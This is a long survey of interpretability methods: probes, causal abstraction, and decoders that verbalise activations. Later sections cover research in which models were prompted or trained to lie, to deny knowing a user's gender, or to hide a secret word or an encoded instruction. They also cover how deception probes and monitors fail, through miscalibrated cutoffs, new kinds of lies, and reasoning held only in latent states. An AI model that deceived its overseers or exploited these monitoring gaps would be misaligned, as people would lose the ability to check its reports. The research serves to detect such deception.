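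| Values in an attention head | Any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys in an attention head | Any invertible matrix, unless the position encoding restricts it |
| Attention heads in a layer | Any reordering |
| Neurons in a feed-forward layer | Any reordering, and in gated layers a rescaling of one branch |

The restriction on queries and keys matters in practice because many models use rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that a re-encoding by rotation must then rotate each pair separately. For a head with 128 numbers, this leaves 64 free angles instead of 8,128. The values have no such restriction, so when one agent sends another its key-value cache, the values could be in any of an enormous number of equivalent codes, and only the sender's weights show which.

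### Matching a network to an algorithm

Inspecting a network helps only if the investigator has a standard for what counts as finding a meaning in it. Causal abstraction is one of the strictest standards. A network carries out an algorithm by this standard if some map translates its states into the algorithm's variables and changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

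*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm stores one variable, whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other person's name.

To test whether a model uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the model on two sentences, one with each kind of giver. An alignment map, which is an invertible function, converts the activation from each run into a new list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for the variable. The researcher copies those entries from one list to the other, converts the result back into an activation and lets the model finish the run. The trial succeeds if the model's answer changes in the way the algorithm predicts. The share of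 successful trials is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, but the definition does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction, the definition excludes almost nothing. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, a map with perfect accuracy exists if four conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must give different inputs different states, every layer must have some state leading to each output, and the network must have enough neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

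The reason is similar to the one that makes an all-powerful probe uninformative. A state that preserves the input determines the value of every variable that any algorithm computes from that input, so a complicated enough map can look up the value and write it into the right entries. After the researcher copies the entries, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network give the required answer, provided the network is capable of giving it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

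They then checked whether such maps can be learned, using networks with random weights, which have not learned any algorithm. On the sentences about giving, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On a simpler task, comparing two pairs of inputs, a map reached over 80% with an untrained network. The two smallest language models do not learn to complete the sentences even after full training, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them, though less well. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are strong evidence that a successful intervention can reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network has learned.

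A linear map may miss information that a network uses in nonlinear form, while an unrestricted map can find any algorithm in any network. Restricting the map to linear ones therefore needs its own justification. The idea of usable information provides part of it, because each transformer layer begins by multiplying the normalised activation by a matrix, which makes linearly encoded information easy to use. But the layer then applies nonlinear functions, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

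The maps' accuracy during training also favours simple ones. The 410-million-parameter model began to complete the sentences correctly after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy did not reflect this change. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear encoding, but they say they cannot formalise this intuition, and linear maps sometimes outperformed the model.

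Another safeguard is to test a map on new material. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. A map that had captured the variable for who gives and who receives should not depend on the names.

Verbalizers are also large nonlinear networks, so the same suspicion applies to them. But it applies less to the rabbit-to-mouse experiment on the carrot couplet than to the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, who trained their maps to make interventions succeed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs to reconstruct activations and tested the change of rhyme separately.

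### Many explanations of one small network

A restriction on the map may still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to enumerate its possible explanations.

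One common strategy first looks for a circuit, a subset of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interprets its neurons. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it fits. For example, "exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

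When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

"Exclusive or" is an unusually permissive test, though. It has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, then showed no clear change. A language model handles far more situations, which may rule out many more explanations. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.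 They argue that anyone who expects the competing explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

They also consider the view that having several valid explanations is harmless if all of them help to predict and control the network. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree. But two explanations can fit every test so far and still disagree about a new case, and an overseer may need a decoder for that case.

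### Quine's translator and the open network

Philosophers know a similar problem from human language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", tries the word on other occasions, and notes when the speakers agree or disagree. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the evidence therefore fits all three translations equally well. Pointing to an ear and a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one does not settle the matter, because the expression the linguist takes for "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

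Quine's broader argument is that different whole theories can fit the same observations, because anyone can save a claim from contrary evidence by adjusting other claims. Two linguists could therefore attribute different theories to the same speaker and both account for everything the speaker says. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation faces a further problem, because rival translations remain possible even after one settles on a complete theory of the physical world. He concluded that no fact makes one of them correct, which is a stronger claim than that the correct one is hard to find.

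Quine thought translation could still be useful. In later work excerpted in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he described translation manuals as better or worse instead of right or wrong. Two rival manuals can each work well, but switching between them from sentence to sentence produces nonsense. His student Donald Davidson compared choosing between interpretations to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which gives us no reason to doubt that temperature is real.

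*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) likens engineers who try to understand a network to Quine's linguist. The comparison works well for someone who sees only inputs and outputs. That person cannot distinguish the two small networks that answer "yes" and "no", and both ways of reading their hidden states fit all the evidence.

But an investigator of a neural network usually has far more evidence than Quine allowed. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Quine and Davidson, who relied on behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed an interpreter all the physical facts about a person. For an artificial network, the corresponding evidence is its structure, weights, activations and history, and an investigator can obtain most of it. In the small example, the weights are enough to settle the question. Quine held that translation would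 remain indeterminate even given "the whole truth about nature", but he also held that only behaviour was relevant to meaning, and someone who rejects the second claim has little reason to accept the first.

Chalmers describes two kinds of facts that could fix the content of a state: information, which is what the state correlates with, and use, which is the later processing and behaviour it drives. For example, a state would represent rabbits if rabbits in the input typically produce it and strengthening it makes the model write about rabbits. Andreas and colleagues, in *Translating Neuralese* (2017), likewise tie the messages of artificial agents to an environment that the agents share with people. Chalmers notes that use alone often leaves content indeterminate, so many theories of mental content now combine use with information.

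Even together, they may not distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". Any change to the network that affects one would affect the other in the same way, so this indeterminacy makes no practical difference to a decoder. Lewis expected some mild indeterminacy like this to remain, but he doubted that radically different interpretations could satisfy all the proper constraints. If they seemed to, he thought a constraint was missing. Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high.

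Davidson noticed a more troublesome trade-off. If someone calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can suppose either that the speaker uses "blue" to mean green or that the speaker is mistaken about emeralds. Similarly, if a model calls insecure code secure, one interpreter might conclude that it believes the code is secure, and another that it believes the code is insecure and aims to deceive. The report fits both interpretations. An investigator who can change the model's internal states can tell them apart by looking for a state that tracks the flaw in the code and testing whether the false report depends on it. But this test requires a map from states to concepts, which brings back the dilemma of Sutter and colleagues. Access to the network's internal states turns much of Quine's indeterminacy into ordinary uncertainty that experiments can reduce, but only if the investigator can defend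 the map.

### When extraction is infeasible

A state may have a definite meaning that takes too much computation to extract, as an encrypted message does for a reader without the key. One example is enough to undo the swap of "yes" and "no", but even someone who has studied many messages with known contents cannot in practice break a strong cipher. A network that uses such a message must be able to read it, so access to the receiving network could help more than a larger decoder would. Extraction can also be hard when nobody has tried to hide anything. Méloux and colleagues cite research on the intrinsic computational difficulty of answering questions about circuits, and suggest that this difficulty may set fundamental limits on interpretability. Chalmers mentions the more remote possibility that some facts about what a network represents are uncomputable because they depend on whether a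 program eventually stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary

These arguments cover every possible network, but the networks in use come from training. Training adjusts all the layers together so later layers can use what earlier ones produce, and separately trained models often develop similar representations. It would be surprising if ordinary training produced strong encryption by accident.

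This is a good reply to the worst cases, but it does not rule out the simplest re-encodings. Training usually starts from random weights drawn from the same distribution for every neuron in a layer, and the usual training methods treat those neurons alike. Training is therefore exactly as likely to produce a given network as the same network with two neurons in a layer swapped, and a decoder with a fixed list of neuron meanings would misread one of the two.

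Much of the difference between two separately trained models still seems to lie in the choice of code. Li and Shen took pairs of such models, searched for re-encodings that aligned their weights, and then averaged the weights in varying proportions. Without alignment, such averages often perform much worse than either model, but after alignment Li and Shen found almost no loss of performance on a standard text benchmark for language models with 160 million parameters, and a small loss for models with billions. An averaged model could perform well even if corresponding states did not mean the same thing, but the result makes a per-network recipe look more promising than the theory alone would.

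### Superposition and the case against it

Many researchers have suspected a further kind of arbitrariness from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120° apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together and the network discards negative readings. With thousands of neurons, far more directions can be nearly perpendicular and so hardly interfere.

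Under superposition, a single neuron helps represent several unrelated features. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If many ways of packing the features are almost equally good, knowing which features share a neuron in one network is little help in predicting which ones share a neuron in another. Researchers have therefore trained a second model for each network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features before studying them.

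Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped introduce the idea, now argues that it was largely a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that most neurons in modern models are readable as they stand. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's response) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

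Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related material step by step. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the combination arbitrary. He also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Under superposition, later neurons should have reassembled the car feature from those dog neurons, but none did.

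The strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. Cammarata modernised its architecture without changing its size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The result held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they pack unrelated concepts together.

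Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on the percentages, because they depend on how weak a response the researcher counts and what qualifies as a single job. With a loose enough definition of "related", almost any mixture could look orderly. The experiments on InceptionV1 are less open to this objection because they compare versions of the same model, but they concern images.

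A readable unit may also contribute little to what the network does. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find fifteen features in GPT-2 small that responded selectively to particular names, in the same kind of sentence that Sutter and colleagues used. Removing a feature weakened the model's preference for the corresponding name, but after all fifteen were removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of sentences.

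Even if Cammarata is right, latent messages would not be readable on their own, because they usually consist of residual-stream activations or caches, which have many exact re-encodings. With readable neurons, though, an investigator could apply the next layer's weights to a message, see which neurons it activates, and use the known functions of those neurons to describe what the layer does with the message. The investigator would still have to identify those functions separately for every network, since training can assign any concept to any neuron.

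## Probing experiments: what simple classifiers find in hidden states

Probes are the simplest of the decoders that researchers train separately for each network. They have read properties as different as parts of speech and deception from hidden states, often with accuracy above 90%. These figures are hard to interpret because a probe can memorise the answers, find information that the network doesn't use, or rely on a quirk of the data that is absent from the next test.

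### Training a probe

The experimenter first chooses a property, such as whether a sentence is about an animal, and collects sentences with known labels. The network processes each sentence, and the experimenter saves the activation at a chosen layer and position. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

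$$p(\text{animal}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the network stays unchanged.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and training gives $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$. If a sentence about a rabbit has the activation (1.5, 0.5), its total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which converts to a probability of 88%. If a sentence about a tax form has the activation (0.2, 1), its total is −1.1, which converts to 25%. With a cutoff at 50%, the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

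The last step is to test the probe on sentences left out of training. This is essential because real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly when there are fewer training examples than numbers in each activation.

For properties with two labels, researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets the order backwards scores close to 0. AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, which makes probes easy to compare but hides how hard it can be to choose a cutoff.

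### Memorisation and effort

Held-out data do not rule out memorisation, because the same words recur in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to identify 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence, so "rabbit" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

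A linear probe identified 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons identified 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy was poor evidence of what ELMo's hidden states encode. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

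Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Control tasks led researchers to stop treating a probe's accuracy as a property of the network alone. Pimentel and colleagues object that these tasks hardly resemble language, since a control task must give "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb. Researchers still use control tasks, but design them around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's chain of thought would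 lead to success when transplanted. Activations from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that makes this search unnecessary. Imagine a sender who has both the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a small batch of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next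 one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j\mid h_j)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of batches, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after batch $i$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on those labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern, the probe learns it from the first few batches and the rest are cheap. Random tags stay expensive because the probe has to learn each word separately.

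The difference was clearest in ELMo's embedding layer, where a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length favoured the real tags, which took 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy favoured the random tags in eight of them, while description length favoured the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. On another set of part-of-speech labels, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on a trained layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights, but the labels took 192 kilobits to send using the trained layer and 294 using the random one.

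### Present but not used

Even a selective probe may find information that makes no difference to the network. To create such a case, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary examples for comparison. In one design, a probe identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time in the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% of the time in the comparison network. Guessing would give 50%.

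Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still nearly equal. The researchers then gave networks an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. They did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant details.

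To find out whether a network uses a property, one can remove it and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe and removed from every activation the component along the probe's direction:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. In the example with rabbits and tax forms, this changes (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 1) to (0.44, 0.88). The probe now gives both sentences a total of −0.5, so it cannot tell them apart. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained one, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then let BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random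 directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

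Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for the best constant guess, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with importance for word prediction. Detailed parts of speech clearly mattered, though some of the damage from removing them came simply from removing 585 directions. The result for phrases applies to the last stage of processing, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did reduce accuracy, but by less than two percentage points.

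Removing a single direction is a weaker test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes cases in which removing a probe's direction affected the model more than removing any of 200 control directions, yet did not erase the property the probe was trained to detect. The paper recommends training a new probe after the removal.

In large language models too, the direction that best predicts whether a statement is true may not be the best one for making the model more truthful. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found some directions that separate true statements from false ones across many domains, and others that work in only one, such as fiction or logic. They added each direction to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a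 wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction, which predicted truth better across domains, lowered the logarithm by 0.07. These effects are small, and the researchers suggest that factual questions may put the general direction at a disadvantage because it also reflects flattery.

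*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reached a similar result by removing individual features. Removing those most closely aligned with a truth probe had a large effect on the probe's output, but changed the model's true-or-false answers far less than removing features that the model also relied on. Different interventions on the same direction can also give different results. In a medical model, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that erasing a direction for correctness reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along it did not correct the model's errors. Munigety found that when prompts changed, features for names in GPT-2 small still responded, but their effect on the answer became much weaker.

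### Probes for truth and deception

A lie, in much of this research, is a statement that a model makes although it consistently asserts the opposite when it has no reason to lie. A probe might catch such a lie even if the text looks innocent. Researchers usually train one on pairs of answers, using a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, to make the model honest in one case and dishonest in the other. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this with four Gemma 3 models, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used similar pairs. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, worked mainly with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models had produced themselves. In each case, probes did very well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, and much worse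 on some other kind:

| Study | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 0.982 to 1.000 | 0.147 to 0.874, depending on model and type of deception |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | up to 1.000 | 0.722 at best |
| Ying and colleagues | above 0.95 | about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lie |
| Al Zami and colleagues | 0.983 on average | 0.732 on average |

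The two unusual kinds of lie in the study by Ying and colleagues depended heavily on context. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as deceptive. Negation alone can also make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions of those statements in layers 4 to 10, although the same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers.

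Some deception probes may not detect deception. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe for the largest Gemma model scored 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on successful lies, so it had probably detected the instruction or the model's reaction to it. Someone monitoring a model can normally read the instructions directly. A word-count classifier performed near chance on the same data, but this comparison is weak if the probe's advantage came from the system prompt.

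Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. The largest model's average AUROC across these styles fell to 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, a probe reached 0.983 on the other four, which Kumar takes as evidence that narrow training data had caused the failure. But the new probe also read a different layer, where a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. The change of layer therefore seems to have mattered more than the additional data.

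The wording of replies can also inflate a probe's score. In the hardest part of Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knows. Of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies, 125 were such denials, while most of its honest answers claimed knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge therefore gave an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Three directions derived from the model's role-play of honest and dishonest characters scored between 0.71 and 0.72. Guessing would score 0.5, but 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

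A direction built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer did better, at 0.793. It also beat the random directions on a Mistral model and, narrowly, on a Qwen model, but not on a Gemma model, for which there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so even when the replies are identical, the result does not prove that the direction detects knowledge.

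A probe can also score lies higher than honest answers in most cases and still fail to flag them. One probe ranked lies about hazardous knowledge with an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies, because the researchers had set its cutoff using ordinary conversations and every lie scored below it. When they set a separate cutoff for each dataset so that 1% of honest answers were flagged, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

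### Trained liars and the comparison with text

Prompted lies may be a poor substitute for lies that a model has learned in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested probes on both. Across 31 open models, probes tended to detect prompted lies better in the more capable ones. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One behaved as if the user were a woman, choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers trained new probes for each of these 13 models instead of reusing old ones.

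They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. For a probe design from the evaluator Apollo Research, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained liars. Another probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had a median AUROC of 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff for calling an answer a lie, so part of the problem was the cutoff.

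A language model that read the chain of thought did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, which favoured this method. This method would also have no text to read if the model being studied reasoned only in latent states.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides evidence against a pessimistic reading of these results. It describes probes that worked very well in Cooney and colleagues' setting after training on a more varied set of falsehoods. These probes combine activations from many layers and positions, whereas the earlier ones used a single layer. Their success suggests that the information was probably in the states and the earlier probes failed to extract it. Ying and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all their domains did well on each of them, including the two unusual kinds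 of lie, but they warn that a new kind of deception could escape a broadly trained probe. *Telling FIBS* reports mixed results from direct comparisons between probes and text-reading monitors.

Probes for harmful requests have a clearer advantage over simple text classifiers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared the two on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. The probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, and the best classifier based on words or prompt length reached 0.728. On prompts from another collection, the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They had apparently learned to detect how harmful a request sounds, which is useful but different from detecting the user's intent.

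### Cheap answers to fixed questions

Probes remain attractive because they need little compute. A linear probe for one layer of Llama-3.1-70B has 8,193 learned parameters, compared with the model's 70 billion. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes used as monitors can reuse a model's internal features instead of running a second language model over the whole text, and that they often detect a problem earlier than text classifiers do.

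Probe results are also easy to check. A probe returns a number, and anyone with the activations and labels can calculate how often it is wrong. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the original study of Apollo's deception probe, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's cutoff. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%. A free-form description of a state would be much harder to check this way.

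A simple probe can only choose from a fixed list of answers, and it can assign a high probability to the wrong one. If a sentence about football had the activation (3, 1), the animal probe would compute a total of 4.5, which gives a 99% probability that the sentence is about an animal. More training data could correct this mistake, but the probe's output still wouldn't show that the sentence is about football. Similarly, a low score from a deception probe doesn't show what else the state represents. Combining thousands of probes would cover more properties, but someone would first have to think of each one.

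A probe needs correct labels, which are especially hard to get for beliefs. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to call the sky green may believe it, or may just produce the words by habit. To label its statement as a lie, researchers need independent evidence of what it believes, which already requires a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues got this evidence from the model's written chain of thought, which is not available when the reasoning is private.

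## Experiments with decoders that answer in words

Unlike a probe, a verbalizer can report that an activation concerns football even if its builders never thought to look for it. Researchers usually start from a copy of the network they want to read. Some use the copy without further training, and others train it on questions with known answers. The most recent approach trains it to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

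### Putting an activation where a word would go

A language model's layers work only on lists of numbers, so an experimenter can replace one token's embedding with an activation of the same length. The prompt might be "Describe the meaning of X", where X is a placeholder. After the model looks up the embeddings, the experimenter replaces the one for X with an activation, such as the one at the line break of the carrot couplet. The model then writes an answer, and its attention heads can copy information from the altered position as they would from an ordinary word.

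An activation from the middle of a network looks quite unlike an embedding, so the copy may respond with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the inserted activation much larger than a typical embedding. They suspect that this helps it pass through the early layers almost unchanged. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert it after the second layer instead, and add it to the placeholder's activation:

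$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the placeholder's activation, $v$ is the activation to be read, and the double bars mean a list's overall size. If $h$ is (3, 4), its size is 5. If $v$ is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to (0, 5) and adds it to $h$, giving (3, 9). The decoder can therefore accept activations of any size. Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacing the placeholder's activation at this layer instead of adding to it, but the activations there grew 100,000-fold during training.

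### Patchscopes and SelfIE: no training

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes experiments of this kind by the prompt, position, model and layer that an activation comes from (the source) and those that receive it (the target). Some older methods are special cases. The logit lens, for example, moves an activation from an intermediate layer straight to the end of the network and shows which token the network would then predict. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also inserts activations into a model that has not been trained to read them.

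These methods need no labelled data, but they rely on an ability that the model may not have. Karvonen and colleagues used untrained models as a baseline on seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was in a given language, and the models scored close to chance. The researchers think the prompt format was probably the cause. If so, the result is weaker evidence that the models lack the ability, but the method is still no easier to use.

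### Activation Oracles: questions with known answers

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. The experimenters use a system prompt to instruct the model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They then train the decoder, which is a copy of the model, on questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They get the correct answers from the system prompt.

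An Activation Oracle is a LatentQA decoder with broader training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle receives one or more neighbouring activations and has to predict the text just before or after them. Any text can supply these examples, so nobody has to label them.
- Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.
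- The remaining 64,000 are LatentQA's questions about system prompts.

The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. Replacing some of the labelled questions with text prediction, while keeping the total at 400,000 examples, made the training data more varied and improved most of the results.

The most demanding tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Twenty of these models each help the user guess a word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it responded to a demand for the word, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining activations. In models trained to deny knowing the user's gender, the oracle identified it 97% of the time, where guessing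 would score 50%. When a model had to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

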